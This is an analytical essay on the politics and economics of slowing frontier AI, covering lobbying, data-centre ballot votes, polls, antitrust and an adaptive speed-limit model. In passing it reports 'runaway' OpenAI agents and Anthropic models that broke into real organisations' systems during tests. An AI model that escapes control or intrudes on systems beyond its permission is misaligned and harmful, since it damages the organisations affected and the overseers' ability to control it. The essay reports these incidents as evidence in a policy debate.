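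Weak rules can grow stronger. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older ways of controlling decisions, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among banks before it became law. But the paper looked only at controls that survived, so it can't show how many rules that started this way failed.

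Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They want companies to start by naming the people who can, and by publishing how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. A company could do this alone without slowing down, so the step is easy to take but would not by itself cause a slowdown.

### Who would fight for a slowdown?

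A slowdown of frontier AI fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics. Everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of disaster, while a few companies and their investors would bear most of the cost.

Those who would lose from a slowdown are unusually rich and well organised. Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, so its suppliers would lose too. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law who was running for Congress. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

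Unions and artists have narrower aims than slowing AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from making them use AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. Neither settlement slowed AI development. Money can settle a dispute about income, as it did in the musicians' recording ban, but it does not satisfy artists who object to any use of their work without consent.

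Opponents of data centres have been much more successful. On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them. Capital B, an American news site, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These local fights are closer to Wilson's interest-group politics. The neighbours of a planned data centre each have a lot at stake, and so do the developer and the landowner. Neighbours can vote against the building without having an opinion about superintelligence. This makes the opposition broad, but a developer could win over some neighbours by paying for new power lines or using less water.

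### Does blocking buildings slow models?

Blocking one data centre rarely slows the development of a model, because the company can build elsewhere or shift existing chips from serving customers to training. Widespread opposition could have a larger effect by delaying every project.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much local opposition could slow AI research. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years. If opposition stretched the doubling time to seven months, it would grow about 11-fold. In Gan's model, research doubles in speed when computing power quadruples, so after two years it would be about 18 per cent slower than without the opposition, but still more than three times as fast as at the start.

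The votes could also affect more than the buildings. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to influence how much computing power data centres provide. But a company with too few chips might cut safety research instead of training, and a company with chips abroad would gain on its rivals. Data-centre limits are therefore a poor substitute for a rule about models, even though more voters support them.

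### Is the alarm fading?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that Amodei published his first essay on pacing soon afterwards, and that his rivals supported it.

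The resignation added to existing alarm. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, had backed the employees' letter on pacing and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). On 3 September, the sponsors of the three state laws said AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, so they asked companies to negotiate a shared pace immediately and let outsiders verify the agreement (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

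Public concern has lasted much longer than interest in any one event. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, the month after Coxon resigned, most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

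These polls measure what people think when asked, while Downs's cycle concerns how much attention they give an issue. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign. A majority that wants slower development but votes on other issues puts little pressure on politicians, especially when companies that oppose a slowdown follow the issue closely.

Journalists had a steady supply of new events to cover. On 21 September, a scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly published a brief on OpenAI's runaway agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The White House Accord followed at the end of September, and Amodei's second essay came two months later.

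The alarm does not seem to have faded by early December, but that was only about twelve weeks after the resignation. Newspapers have less and less to report about a single accident such as Fukushima, whereas new AI models can keep producing incidents. Attention could still fall if the incidents stopped or people got used to them. Downs also expected interest to decline once people learned the cost of a solution. In the days after the midterms, investors sold off $2.5 trillion of technology shares, which Smith links to the political change.

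### Would Washington support a slowdown?

The United States ended its civil nuclear explosions program by cutting the budget. No government can end frontier AI that way, because private companies own the leading models. The American government could restrict those companies, but it wants their products for its armed forces.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strong that interest can be. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert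 Smith Freehills Kramer.

That dispute was about how the military could use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about a slowdown. But companies now know that they could lose government business if they limit their models against officials' wishes. Officials would have a similar complaint about a slowdown if they thought it was delaying something the military needed.

The White House has resisted slowing AI mainly to keep its lead over China, ABC News reported. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state rules, while the states are moving towards similar requirements. Trump also backed more data centres when he unveiled the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). His position has shifted, since the accord accepts outside audits, but neither the accord nor the June order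 limits the pace of development.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They could hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump could veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A bipartisan bill such as the FRONTIER Act therefore has a better chance of becoming law than a stricter one with only Democratic support.

Companies that agree to slow down together also risk being sued. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Companies that lose such cases can have to pay three times the damage they caused. The state lawmakers' proposed framework would be an open agreement among competitors, so it could be riskier for companies than separate promises.

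Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman says OpenAI need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit that Congress imposed on every company would avoid the antitrust problem. The lawsuit therefore gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to seek a law, which would also be harder to abandon than a promise.

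### Could a pause produce the evidence to end it?

Most recent calls to slow AI are based on its risks. The employees and executives want time to make AI safe, so research could in principle satisfy them. Some other calls set a condition that research alone cannot meet. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The 2015 summit on gene editing had set much the same two conditions.

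Some uses of AI also show signs of becoming taboo. Many people think a machine should never decide to launch a nuclear weapon, however reliable it is, and some artists think it wrong to train a model on their work. These objections could persist whatever safety research achieves, but they would not slow the development of frontier models as a whole.

How a slowdown could produce evidence depends on how people learn about the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where people expand a technology and see what happens, from learning by waiting, where understanding improves with time. Expanding a technology risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays its benefits.

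In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at first. A company chooses how far to expand it in each period and cannot shrink it again. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. The regulator sets a cap for each period, leaves the company free to act below it, and adjusts it as evidence arrives.

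Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If the company had no private information, the regulator could do no better than choose the path itself, so the cap follows that path. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because it benefits from waiting, and they prove that society then does at least as well as it would on the regulator's path.

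A regulator might announce a strict rule and later no longer want to enforce it, perhaps because the technology has already spread. The company could also change its behaviour now to get a softer rule later. The second result is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that provides the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

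An example with invented numbers shows why a small step can be better than a pause. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a technology will bring benefits of 10 a year at full scale, and a 20 per cent chance that it will do harm of 30 a year. Benefits and harms are proportional to scale, and nobody can reduce the scale later. A year's pause has a 20 per cent chance of revealing whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, while a year at one-tenth scale has a 60 per cent chance.

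| Choice in the first year | Expected value, year 1 | Expected value, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to full scale | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pause | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Go to one-tenth scale | 0.2 | 5.24 | 5.44 |

With these numbers, the pause would be best only if waiting had more than a 57 per cent chance of revealing the answer. But if the technology could do its full damage even at one-tenth scale, the small step would lose 5.2 in the first year and become the worst choice. People who want to halt AI and people who want to pace it disagree partly about which of these situations applies.

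Researchers could still learn during a pause on training by studying existing models, though Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught them little. His proposed waiting periods resemble a speed limit, but they are fixed and would not adjust to new evidence as Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, and this may happen more slowly at larger scales. Waiting then also gives the technology time to become safe, and an adaptive limit is still the best policy. But the model assumes only one company and a regulator able to enforce the limit. It leaves out rivals who could go ahead, and no American agency yet has the power to set such a limit.

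Evidence about AI safety may also become outdated. The UN panel warned that stopping the OpenAI incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Reassuring results on *E. coli* K-12 applied to thousands of later experiments with the same bacterium, but safety results for one AI model apply less well to its successor. Officials could therefore have enough evidence to raise a limit one step at a time but never enough to remove it.

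### Frontier AI and the conditions

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. Several conditions could reverse, especially if the United States and China came to fear AI more than they feared each other.

| Condition | Does frontier AI share it? | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Yes, and they pay for better models | Towards fading |
| Security interest | Yes, in Washington and Beijing | Towards fading, unless both governments want a limit they can verify |
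| Good substitute | No, since older models do less | Towards fading |
| Workarounds | Yes, through distillation, open-weight models and cheaper training | Towards fading |
| Many able to go ahead | Few at the frontier, because advanced chips are scarce, but more can follow | Towards lasting for now, and less so each year |
| Rules that are hard to repeal | Hardly, since most measures are voluntary or require only reports | Towards fading |
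| Organised opponents | Yes, but the strongest oppose data centres, and the industry is organised too | Weakly towards lasting |
| Public alarm | Widespread in polls, but seldom decides votes | Towards lasting while incidents continue |
| Evidence of safety | Not yet, though most objections are risk-based | Towards lasting until it arrives, then towards a gradual easing |
| Lost skills | Unlikely, because companies would keep working on existing models | Towards fading |
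| Outside shock | Possibly, if the fall in AI shares continues | Towards lasting if money runs short, towards fading if a war or crisis makes AI more valuable |
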